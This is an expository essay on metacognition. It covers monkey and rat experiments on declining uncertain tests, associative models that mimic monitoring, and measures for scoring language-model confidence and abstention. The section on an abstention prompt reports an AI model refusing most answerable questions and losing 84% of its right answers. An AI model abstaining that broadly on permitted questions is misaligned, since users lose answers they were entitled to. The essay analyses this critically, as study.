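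Hampton then changed the monkeys' memory directly by showing no image before the delay on some trials, which left them nothing to remember. The monkeys declined the great majority of these tests. In most experiments, researchers have to infer what an animal knows from how well it performs, but Hampton knew in advance that the monkeys had no relevant memory. The monkeys also had no earlier experience of such trials to learn from.

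He also tested delays of 12.5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 seconds. The monkeys declined more often after longer delays. Crystal and Foote reproduce the curves of one monkey that met both criteria. As the delay grew, its accuracy fell further on forced tests than on tests it had chosen, so the difference was largest at the long delays.

Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, raise the possibility that the monkeys simply learned to decline after a long wait, when taking the pellet was better than taking a test they would probably fail. That could account for much of the rise in declining. It explains the difference in accuracy less well, because all the trials at a given delay involve the same wait, so a monkey that went only by the wait could not pick out the trials on which it remembered.

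Hampton's 2009 review considers a subtler cue. A monkey might be attentive on some trials and distracted on others, and might recognise which from its posture or general arousal. It could then learn to accept tests when attentive, and so do better on tests it chose than on forced ones without checking its memory. For this to explain the trials with no image, however, the attentive state would have to begin only when an image appeared. Hampton tentatively concludes, by elimination, that some form of introspection is the most likely explanation.

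Crystal and Foote are less convinced by the trials with no image. On these trials, the monkey last saw an image during the previous trial, and its memory of that image has had a long time to fade. A monkey that declined whenever its memory was faint would decline here too, whether or not it treated the faintness as a sign that it would answer wrongly.

The original result came from only two monkeys. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested six and found that they too were more accurate when they could decline and carried the behaviour over to new conditions. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended on two unusual animals, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over faint traces.

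### Rats and the length of a noise

In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted Hampton's design, replacing the picture with the length of a noise. A rat heard one of eight noises lasting from 2 to 8 seconds, each about 22% longer than the next shortest. The four shortest (up to 3.62 seconds) counted as short, and the rest (4.42 seconds and up) counted as long. Noises near the middle of the range were the hardest to classify.

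After the noise, two holes usually lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one of them, two levers came out for the test, one for "short" and one for "long". The correct lever earned six pellets and the wrong one earned none. If the rat poked its nose into the other hole, it skipped the test and got three pellets. On a third of trials, only the test hole lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

The rats declined more often as the noises got harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell, and it fell further on forced tests than on chosen ones. Crystal and Foote plot the three rats separately. One declined at most about a fifth of its tests at any level of difficulty, while the other two declined a much larger share of the hard ones.

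Under these payoffs, a rat that cares only about the average number of pellets never gains by declining a two-choice test. The rats still declined some tests, which suggests that they valued a guaranteed reward or had developed some habit of taking the three free pellets. The payoffs alone would not explain why they were more accurate on the hard tests they chose to take.

Foote and Crystal presented their result as the first demonstration that rats know when they do not know the answer. It is not obvious why rats should succeed where pigeons had failed. The rats waited eight minutes between trials, while the pigeons in the earlier experiments waited about 20 seconds. A pigeon may have been more willing to take the test despite a poor memory because another trial would soon follow. If so, the trial design would explain the different results, and we could learn little from them about which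 species can monitor their own memory.

Hampton objects that the experiment never switched to new sounds. The rats heard the same eight noises throughout, so they could have learned to decline noises of roughly middle length. They decided before the levers appeared, so they couldn't use any hesitation over the levers as a cue. But they decided after hearing the noise, which gave them all the information they needed to judge how hard the test would be. In Hampton's monkey experiment, the picture alone gave no information about whether the monkey would still remember it after the delay. Requiring the decision in advance is therefore a stronger control in a memory test than in a perceptual one.

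### Betting on an answer already given

In a 2007 paper, Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers. In their memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. A blind guess would be right one time in nine. Before finding out whether it was right, the monkey chose between icons for a high and a low bet.

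A high bet won three video tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. A low bet won one token whatever the answer. Once the monkey had enough tokens, it received food for them. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, on average, so it beats the low bet when *p* is above two thirds. (Eaton and colleagues describe a losing high bet as winning nothing rather than costing tokens, which would lower the threshold to one third.)

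The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. This arrangement needs no forced trials, because the monkey answers every question and the experimenter can measure its accuracy for each kind of bet directly. It also provides answers on trials that an animal would have declined if given the choice, including those where it underestimated its chance of being right.

*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), an earlier version of the work, reports that the monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual tasks. When they moved to a new perceptual task, and then to the memory task, their bets followed their accuracy immediately. A monkey that had only learned to bet low on certain stimuli would have had to start again, because the new tasks used different stimuli. Foote and Crystal's rats faced no such change, so Hampton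 considers the monkey result much less likely to be explained by learned links to particular stimuli.

Kornell's transfer test does less to rule out an explanation based on response time. Kornell and his colleagues found that slow answers went with errors and with low bets, so a monkey could have learned during the perceptual tasks to bet low after any slow answer. Errors were probably slow in the memory task as well, so the same habit would have worked there from the first trial and could explain the immediate transfer. Having the monkey decide before it tries to answer, as Hampton did, would rule out this explanation, but the monkey could not then use what it learns about its own memory by trying.

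Subias and colleagues describe less artificial tests that obtain a judgement after the answer. The animal must go to a different place to collect any reward, and must set off before it finds out whether it was right, so a confident animal has reason to leave early. These tests take much less training than a system of tokens but are less precise. The researchers recommend testing the same species in several ways, because each leaves different explanations open, but they add that an animal might use a different strategy in each task. Judgements made before and after a test seem to rely on different mechanisms, so success at both need not come from one ability.

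### A cue that varies from trial to trial

Higher accuracy on chosen trials than on forced trials of the same difficulty is good evidence against a rule tied to a fixed, observable cue. Suppose a rat declined a certain proportion of 3.62-second noises based only on their duration. It would be no more accurate on the ones it chose to classify than on the ones it was forced to classify.

But the same noise, like the dolphin's tones, can make a different impression each time. A rat that declined whenever a noise sounded middling would decline the trials on which it was most likely to press the wrong lever. It would then be more accurate on the trials it chose to take than on forced trials, especially with the harder noises. The experimenter can't keep the impression constant by repeating the same noise. Similarly, a memory can be fainter on some trials than on others even after the same delay.

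Smith and colleagues showed in 2008 that a model with no monitoring can meet both of Inman and Shettleworth's criteria. They attributed this partly to the direct reward for declining, which monkeys and rats had both received as food pellets. Crystal and Foote accepted in 2009 that the model applied to their own rats. They had planned to test whether the rats would decline appropriately with new stimuli, but Crystal writes that models of this kind had made such a test less promising.

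## Scoring the results: separating willingness to decline from the ability to spot errors

The chosen-forced advantage is the share of trials declined times the gap in accuracy between kept and declined trials, so it depends on how often a subject declines as well as on how well it chooses what to decline. A rat that declines 5% of its tests can gain at most 5 points, even if it would have failed every test it declined. A rat that declines half its tests gains 10 points if it passes 80% of those it keeps and would have passed 60% of those it declined, even though it is much worse at choosing which tests to decline. Scorers therefore need separate measures of willingness to decline and the ability to spot errors.

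An invented language model can illustrate how the usual measures work. It faces 1,000 questions: 500 easy ones, of which it would get 90% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it would get 30% right. It can tell only whether a question is easy or hard, so its confidence is 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one. It answers the easy questions and abstains on the hard ones. If it had to answer every question, the results would be as follows.

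| Kind | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 450 | 50 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 150 | 350 |
| Both | | 600 | 400 |

### Coverage and selective accuracy

Let *cᵢ* be the system's confidence on question *i*, let *zᵢ* be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *t* be the threshold. With *n* questions in all,

coverage = (number of questions with *cᵢ* ≥ *t*) / *n*,

selective accuracy = (number with *cᵢ* ≥ *t* and *zᵢ* = 1) / (number with *cᵢ* ≥ *t*).

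The invented model has a coverage of 500/1,000, or 50%, and a selective accuracy of 450/500, or 90%. If its threshold were lowered below 0.3, it would answer everything, and its selective accuracy would fall to 60% with no change in its knowledge.

The risk-coverage curve shows all such possibilities at once. Risk means the error rate among the questions answered, or 1 minus selective accuracy. The scorer starts with a confidence threshold so high that the system answers almost nothing, lowers it step by step, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. The invented model's risk is 10% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage. If its confidence had been unrelated to whether its answers were right, the risk would have been about 40% at every level of coverage. Some researchers report the area under this curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. The area can be low because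 the system is good at choosing which questions to answer or because it seldom errs on any of them.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The scorer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

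ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

For the invented model this is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.3|, which is 0.

Scorers commonly sort probabilities into fifteen bins of equal width, as *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) does. How they treat the bin edges can matter, because models tend to give round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that several models often give probabilities exactly on the edge between two bins, so the result depends on which bin the scorer puts them in.

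Much of a large expected calibration error (ECE) may be overconfidence. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan, and put the same questions to GPT-4, an older model, 87 times. In three formats, the people averaged 73%, 73% and 52% correct, with average confidence of 72%, 70% and 56%. GPT-4 averaged 87%, 88% and 78% correct, but its average confidence stayed between 93% and 97%.

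Calibration curves are hard to interpret. Guggenmos and Wyart (2022) point out in *Reverse engineering of metacognition* that random error in people's reports is enough to produce the well-known finding that people are most overconfident on hard tasks.

### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination. Pick one of the system's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

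AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

A value of 0.5 means no discrimination between right and wrong answers, and 1 means perfect separation. The hypothetical model has 600 right and 400 wrong answers, which make 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
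|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 450 × 350 = 157,500 | 157,500 |
| Easy | Easy | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | 11,250 |
| Hard | Hard | 150 × 350 = 52,500 | 26,250 |
| Hard | Easy | 150 × 50 = 7,500 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 195,000, and 195,000/240,000 is 0.81.

The name comes from another way to calculate the same number, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes. For each threshold, the scorer plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it, then takes the area under the curve. At a threshold of 0.9, the invented model keeps 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones.

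AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so a system can do well on it and badly on ECE. In the rheumatology study, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as the invented model's, but an ECE of 0.331. The two measures can also favour different signals. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that Anthropic's Sonnet stated along with its answer with the probability it gave to "True" when asked afterwards whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.048 against 0.075), and the later judgement had the better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). But the comparison used only 99 questions, and the other model tested, DeepSeek, missed only nine of them. Small differences in AUROC mean little with so few errors. The rheumatology study does not calculate AUROC when there are fewer than five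 right or five wrong answers.

An AUROC above 0.5 may also be of no practical use. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.68 for small models that gave nearly all their responses the top confidence rating. Only 3 to 13% of responses received a lower rating, and all of the discrimination came from those. No threshold could make such a model abstain on more than that share of responses.

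### The same scores with and without spotting errors

The invented model is perfectly calibrated, with a selective accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.81, but the whole 0.81 comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. The model gives every easy question the same confidence and every hard question the same lower confidence. Among the easy questions, all 22,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are therefore ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 11,250/22,500, or 0.50. Among the hard questions it is 26,250/52,500, also 0.50.

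We will call this model the sorter and compare it with a second invented model, the checker. The checker has the same accuracy on each kind of question, but it detects some of its own errors. It states a confidence of 0.9 when it answers and 0.3 when it abstains.

| | Sorter | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered (right, wrong) | 450, 50 | 380, 20 |
| Easy questions declined (right, wrong if forced) | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
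| Hard questions answered (right, wrong) | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| Hard questions declined (right, wrong if forced) | 150, 350 | 80, 320 |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, easy questions | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, hard questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two models have identical scores over all 1,000 questions. Only the scores within each kind of question show that the checker can pick out some of its errors among questions of equal difficulty, so a report that omits them does not distinguish the two models. The chosen-forced advantage over all the questions is likewise the same for both models, at 30 points, because each is 90% right when it chooses to answer and 60% right when forced. Among the easy questions alone, it is 0 for the sorter and 5 points for the checker.

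A "kind" can be as narrow as one question asked repeatedly. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each, in which the AUROC is 0.9 for all twenty responses together but 0.5 for each question separately. A model would produce these numbers if it got one question right nine times and the other once, and had a fixed confidence for each question, higher for the first. The paper proposes calculating an AUROC for each question and averaging them. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have to be left out, because AUROC compares correct responses with incorrect ones.

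When the kinds of question are broader, the scorer can average the AUROCs from each group, weighting each group by its number of right-wrong pairs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this with questions grouped by difficulty score and finds that stated confidence still has an average AUROC of 0.74, so at least some models do more than sort questions by kind. Experiments are needed to measure how much other information they use. A high AUROC within a group can't be due to the cue that defined the group, but it may be due to a finer cue that varies within it.

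### Meta-d′ and the advantage of being good at the task

Another weakness of AUROC is that it tends to rise with accuracy. A subject that often guesses will sometimes be right with little confidence, which lowers its AUROC even though the low confidence is justified. Guggenmos and Wyart describe how this can mislead, using research on schizophrenia. Studies had reported that people with schizophrenia were worse at judging their own answers, but a meta-analysis found the deficit only in studies that had not controlled for how well people did the task.

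Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is an attempt to remove this effect. It starts from *d*′, the standard measure of how well a subject tells two kinds of stimulus apart. For a listener that must call tones High or Low,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of High tones it calls High, *F* is the share of Low tones it calls High, and *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, *d*′ is about 2. If they are 69% and 31%, it is about 1.

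Signal detection theory then predicts how well this listener's confidence could separate its right answers from its errors if confidence made full use of the evidence behind each answer. Confidence would be higher the further an impression fell from the cut-off between High and Low. The predicted AUROC is about 0.66 for an unbiased listener with a *d*′ of 1 and about 0.80 for one with a *d*′ of 2. Both listeners use all their evidence, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from how well they hear.

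Meta-d′ is the *d*′ that such an ideal listener would need in order to produce the discrimination actually observed. The ratio, called the M-ratio, is

M-ratio = meta-d′ / *d*′.

If a listener has a *d*′ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets a ratio above 1 as confidence carrying more information than expected, which could happen if a subject kept considering the question after answering.

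The correction is imperfect. Guggenmos and Wyart cite work showing that the M-ratio still varies with accuracy when confidence has its own noise, separate from sensory noise. In real data, it also varies with people's overall confidence, which should not affect a measure of discrimination.

Both *d*′ and the ratio are undefined when a language model answers an open-ended question such as "Who wrote this book?", because there are no two categories to tell apart. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore uses a measure from information theory. Measures of this type take the mutual information (how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right) and divide it by the entropy of correctness (how much uncertainty there was to begin with). The sorter would score about 0.30 over all its questions but 0 within each kind, so this measure needs the same breakdown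 by difficulty.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* found that the amount of this information varied almost twofold among four models and did not rise or fall with their accuracy. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that more accurate models had less of it, but that result was largely an artefact of the automatic grader, which had treated long and short answers differently. All of these measures depend on correct grading, because marking a right answer wrong makes the model's confidence in it look misplaced.

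### What a change of threshold can alter

A system can become more willing to answer by lowering its threshold, or by keeping the threshold and becoming more confident about everything. The table assumes that the scorer has a confidence and a forced answer for every question, and that adding to the confidences doesn't push any of them to the maximum of 1.

| Measure | Lower threshold | Same amount added to every confidence |
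|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can rise | Can rise |
| Selective accuracy | Can change | Can change |
| Risk-coverage curve | Same curve, different point on it | Same curve, different point on it |
| ECE | No change | Can change |
| AUROC | No change | No change |
| Meta-d′ and M-ratio | No change | No change in theory |

If the scorer has only the answers the system chose to give, even the measures in the lower half of the table can change with the threshold. At its usual threshold, the sorter answers only easy questions, all with the same confidence, so its AUROC on them is 0.50. When it answers every question, its AUROC is 0.81.

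Selective accuracy is the figure most likely to mislead when two systems answer different shares of the questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to the option they choose. Two of them, Mercury Decide and Clef, had the same AUROC of 0.865. At a cut-off of 0.90, Mercury Decide kept 1,042 of 1,273 answers, of which 7.4% were wrong, while Clef kept 832, of which 3.4% were wrong. Clef's error rate was less than half of Mercury Decide's, but it kept 161 fewer right answers as well as 49 fewer wrong ones. If each right answer earns a point, Mercury Decide scores higher when the penalty for an error is below about 3.3 points, and Clef scores higher above that. A fairer comparison of their ability to spot errors would set each model's cut-off so that both answered the same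 share of questions, such as 70%, or compare the whole risk-coverage curves.

### Getting answers to the questions a system declined

Coverage and selective accuracy don't measure how a system would have done on the questions it declined. Suppose the sorter had misjudged its hard questions and would have got 60% of them right. Its coverage would still be 50% and its selective accuracy 90%, but its ECE would be 0.15 instead of 0, its AUROC would be 0.70, and it would have withheld 300 right answers instead of 150.

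To find out whether a subject would have got the declined questions wrong, the tester has to force an answer, as researchers do with animals. This is easier with a language model, because the tester can ask the same question again in a fresh conversation, forbid abstention, and compare the forced answer with the model's earlier stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues came close to this when they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, and roughly nine in ten of the additional answers it gave were wrong. Changing the instructions may also change the model's answers, so the tester should check that it still gives the same answers to the questions it answered before.

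### A prompt that made a model more cautious

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of getting models to abstain on questions with no valid answer, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. It proposes a method that adjusts features inside the model, and compares it with a plain instruction not to guess and to respond "unanswerable" when the image does not support an answer.

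With the instruction, LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, abstained on 93.8% of the unanswerable questions in a visual question set called UNK-VQA, up from 33.2% without it. But the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 37.5% to 6.1%, so the rise in abstention alone would overstate how well the instruction worked.

The last two columns below restate such results as the net share of right answers the model lost and the net share of answers to unanswerable questions the instruction prevented. The text-only rows are for a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, which received the same instruction with "text" in place of "image".

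| Model and questions | Right when answerable | Abstained when unanswerable | Right answers lost | Unfounded answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, images | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% → 82.4% | 5% | 39% |
| Qwen, facts from several passages | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% → 90.9% | 25% | 46% |

The instruction suppressed LLaVA's right answers almost as much as its unfounded ones. The average of its two scores was almost exactly 50%, the same as a model would get by abstaining on every question. Hasanov and colleagues call such prompting a coarse global control. The same instruction raised their main score on average on another set of visual questions, but they attribute the gain to "a broad shift towards caution rather than selective abstention". But the instruction was fairly selective with Qwen on mathematics, so an abstention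 prompt doesn't always act like a change of threshold.

These scores count an abstention on any answerable question as a failure, even if the model would have answered it wrongly. LLaVA initially got fewer than four in ten answerable questions right, so much of its new caution on them may have been justified. Losing five sixths of its right answers is still a real drawback.

### What a laboratory's figures can show

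Some AI companies now publish the number of abstentions alongside right and wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives all three for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which the model cannot look anything up. The company Artificial Analysis designed the test to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

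Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. We can learn little about abstention from this score alone. A model that gets 60% right and 3% wrong and abstains on the rest scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 78% right and 21% wrong, but their selective accuracies are 95% and 79%. The breakdown into three grades removes this ambiguity because it gives coverage and selective accuracy directly.

Anthropic also compares the model with its predecessor, Mythos 5. The newer model abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. This is roughly what would happen if Anthropic had changed only the threshold for answering and the extra answers were about 50% likely to be right, since such answers add nothing to the net score on average. It could equally happen if the new model knew more but had become worse at spotting its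 errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require forced answers to the questions each model declined, its confidence in those answers, and separate results for questions of similar difficulty.

Other summary scores have the same limits. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines a hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. The sorter's rate is 50/550, or 9%, but it would be 100% if the sorter answered everything, even though its knowledge would be the same. On one version of Artificial Analysis's rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model could reach that figure by recognising its errors or by abstaining on nearly everything. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. In October 2026, Artificial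 Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed.

The three grades also don't measure calibration. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model got 12.1% wrong and was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right and a selective accuracy of about 73%. The notes call this "well-calibrated rather than overconfident", but counts of right, wrong and unsure responses include no stated confidence to compare with accuracy. The figures would be the same even if the model had been far too cautious and would have got half of the unsure questions right.

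## Checking the result against a model with no monitoring

In 2008, Smith and colleagues ran a response-strength model through the standard test, and it passed without monitoring. Anyone designing a test can run the same check.

### The model step by step

In a task that Smith's group has given to macaques, a box on a screen contains lit pixels at one of 60 densities. Levels 1 to 30 are sparse and levels 31 to 60 are dense. The subject can answer "sparse", answer "dense" or decline. The numbers below are invented to keep the sums simple.

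As with the dolphin's tones, a box at level *s* produces a noisy impression *x*, with standard deviation σ. If σ is 4, a box at level 28 gives an impression between 24 and 32 about two thirds of the time.

Each answer has a learned strength that depends on the impression. "Sparse" is strongest at level 1, the clearest case, and weakens as the impression gets denser. "Dense" is its mirror image:

strength of "sparse" = e^(−0.1(*x* − 1)),

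strength of "dense" = e^(−0.1(60 − *x*)).

Learning theorists often use an exponential curve like this to describe how a response trained on one stimulus carries over to less and less similar ones. Each strength is 1 at its own end of the scale, and the two are equal at 30.5, where both have fallen to about 0.05.

Declining has a strength of 0.10 whatever the impression, as a result of past rewards for declining.

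On every trial, the model gives whichever response is strongest. The strength of "sparse" exceeds 0.10, the strength of declining, when the impression is below about 24, and the strength of "dense" exceeds it when the impression is above about 37. The model declines when the impression is between those values.

If the model is shown 1,000 boxes at level 28, about 160 give an impression below 24, and it correctly answers "sparse". Another 12 give an impression above 37, and it wrongly answers "dense". It declines the other 828. Its accuracy on chosen trials is therefore 160/172, or 93%. On forced trials it can't decline, so it answers "sparse" whenever the impression is below 30.5. That happens 734 times, so its accuracy is 73%. Accuracy is higher on chosen trials because most of the misleading impressions fall between 24 and 37, where the model declines if it can.

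| True level | Declined when possible | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| 28 | 83% | 73% | 93% |
| 30 | 89% | 55% | 62% |

The model meets Inman and Shettleworth's first criterion because it declines more often as the boxes get harder. It also meets the second, a chosen-forced advantage that grows with difficulty, up to level 28. At level 30 the advantage shrinks, because a box there is almost as likely to look dense as sparse and even the more extreme impressions are unreliable. An experiment that used only levels 10, 20, 24 and 28, and their counterparts on the dense side, would not show this drop.

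The strength of declining controls the range of impressions the model declines. At a strength of 0.20, the model would decline impressions from about 17 to 44. At 0.05 it would never decline, because one of the two answers would always be stronger than declining.

The constant strength also means that moving an animal to new stimuli, a transfer test, can rule out a learned link between declining and particular stimuli but not a tendency to decline that was never tied to any stimulus. Crystal and Foote consider an animal that has learned two tasks but could decline in only one of them. If the experimenter adds the decline response to the second task, the model declines the hard stimuli there from the first trial, because it already has strengths for the two answers, both weak near the boundary, and its tendency to decline carries over. Hampton's imagined dolphin, moved to a new range of pitches,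 would pass in the same way once it had learned which tones were high and which were low.

Crystal and Foote assume that when an animal has never practised the second task, its tendency to give any of the answers starts out weak, so it usually declines. An animal that declines most trials of an unfamiliar task may look suitably cautious for this reason alone.

### Applying the model to a fading memory

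A memory test has no scale of density or pitch, but Crystal and Foote argue that memory strength can serve as the scale instead. In their model, the tendency to pick the remembered image weakens as the memory fades, while the tendency to decline to answer stays constant.

Suppose that a memory starts with a strength of 1 and halves every 50 seconds, and that declining has a strength of 0.25. At Hampton's delays of 12.5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 seconds, the memory's average strength would be 0.84, 0.71, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.06. The monkey would usually take the test after the short delays and usually decline after the longest. At 100 seconds, the memory and declining are equally strong on average, so small variations in the memory determine the choice. The monkey would take the test when the memory happened to be stronger than usual, which is also when it is more likely to pick the right image. It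 would therefore be more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones with the same delay.

The trials on which Hampton showed no image fit the same scheme. If the monkey last saw an image five minutes earlier, on the previous trial, the strength of that memory would now be about 0.02, far below the 0.25 for declining.

Crystal and Foote argue that a response can depend on the state of an animal's memory without being metamemory. Choosing the matching image also depends on the state of memory, they point out, and nobody calls that metacognition. They distinguish a primary representation, such as the trace of the image, from a secondary representation about the primary one, such as knowing that one doesn't know the answer. Giving an animal separate responses for matching and declining does not show that it has both kinds of representation. They want separate evidence that declining depends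 on the secondary kind, and they thought in 2009 that no existing experiment with a decline response had supplied it.

### Models based on payoffs

The response-strength model assumes that declining has the right strength to win in the middle of the stimulus range. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, derive the choice from payoffs instead. In their behavioural-economic model, the animal has a noisy impression of the stimulus and makes whichever response has the highest expected payoff given that impression.

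They applied it to Foote and Crystal's rats, which classified noises as short or long. If the noise gives an impression *x*, the expected payoff for answering "short" is

*Q*(short) = *P*(short | *x*) × *A*,

where *A* is the reward for a correct answer and *P*(short | *x*) is the probability, by Bayes' theorem, that a noise giving this impression was a short one. The payoff for "long" has the same form, and the payoff for declining is constant.

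The rats got six pellets for a correct answer and three for declining. With those rewards, a subject that tries only to maximize its average number of pellets never gains by declining, so Jozefowiez and his co-authors made the model averse to risk. They raised each number of pellets to a power *c* and found that 0.46 fitted the rats best. At that value, six pellets are worth 2.28 and three are worth 1.66, so the model declines when the better answer has less than about a 73% chance of being right.

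They estimated the noise in the rats' hearing from the forced trials and then chose *c* to match how often the rats declined. The estimated noise was large, at 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, which means a four-second sound would seem to last between about 2.7 and 5.8 seconds on two thirds of trials. With the noise and *c* both fixed, they had nothing left to adjust when they predicted accuracy on chosen trials, so this part was a real test of the model.

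The model met both criteria, since it declined more often as the noises got harder and was more accurate on chosen trials. But it declined the easiest noises less often than the rats did. It also predicted higher accuracy on chosen trials for every noise, whereas the rats showed this only for the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues remarked that the model was in this sense better at "metacognition" than the rats. These differences weaken any claim that rats actually choose the way the model does, but they don't harm the main argument that a subject can meet both criteria without monitoring.

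Jozefowiez and colleagues first modeled forgetting as noise that made the memory of an item more variable as the delay grew. This version failed to reproduce the behavior of Hampton's monkeys in a memory test. With longer delays, the monkeys kept declining more often, whereas the model declined more often at first and then less often.

In the box example, the model declines 83% of the time at level 28 when σ is 4. If σ rises to 20, its impressions scatter so widely that only 25% fall between 24 and 37, the range in which it declines. It then answers most of the boxes, even though its answers are little better than guesses. This happens because its boundaries are fixed and don't widen when its impressions get worse.

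Crystal and Foote's version doesn't have this problem because a faded memory is weak instead of noisy, and a weak memory always leads to declining. Neither model contains any monitoring, but they make opposite predictions for long delays, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the other.

To fix their model, Jozefowiez and colleagues let the decision depend on the length of the delay as well as on the remembered item. The model could then learn how much reward each choice earned at each delay. The region in which declining earned the most reward widened as the delay lengthened, and the model met both criteria. To keep the simulation simple, they assumed that the animal perceived the delay without error.

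They themselves raise the obvious objection that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of delays, perhaps too few to learn a separate payoff for each. They reply that both monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalised from that. They also note that one monkey was no more accurate on chosen trials in this part of the experiment, and they take this as a sign that it was relying on the delay alone.

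The repaired model can also explain why Sutton and Shettleworth's pigeons declined more often after long delays but were no more accurate on the tests they took. A pigeon that relied entirely on the length of the delay would behave this way. Jozefowiez and colleagues prefer this explanation to the conclusion that pigeons lack metacognition, which would not explain why delay affected how often the birds declined. But the model doesn't predict which species will rely mainly on the delay.

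The third model learns its values from experience. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) used simple reinforcement learning, much like that of the learner with four tones, to model macaques that avoided the hardest trials of a perceptual task even though they did not get feedback after every trial. Couchman and colleagues had argued in 2010 that associative learning could not explain this result, but Le Pelley's model reproduced its main features using learned values. This addresses one complaint about the response-strength model, that its modellers set the strengths by hand.

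### Two models with the same predictions

In 2016, Smith and two colleagues criticised this modelling, including a method that they acknowledged Smith had introduced. They reported that journal editors and reviewers had recommended rejecting papers on animal metacognition because an associative model fitted the data.

One macaque completed about 3,000 trials of the task with the sparse and dense boxes. Its results gave 180 proportions to explain, one for each of the three responses at each of the 60 levels. A response-strength model fitted these well, with an average error of 0.019. The model had two adjustable numbers, one for how steeply the strengths fell and one for how strong declining was.

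They then fitted what they called a metacognitive model, which has two thresholds on the scale of density, like the two cut-offs on the dolphin's scale of pitch. This model also has two adjustable numbers, the positions of the thresholds, which were fitted at 27.1 and 34.2. Its average error was 0.014, slightly lower than the other model's.

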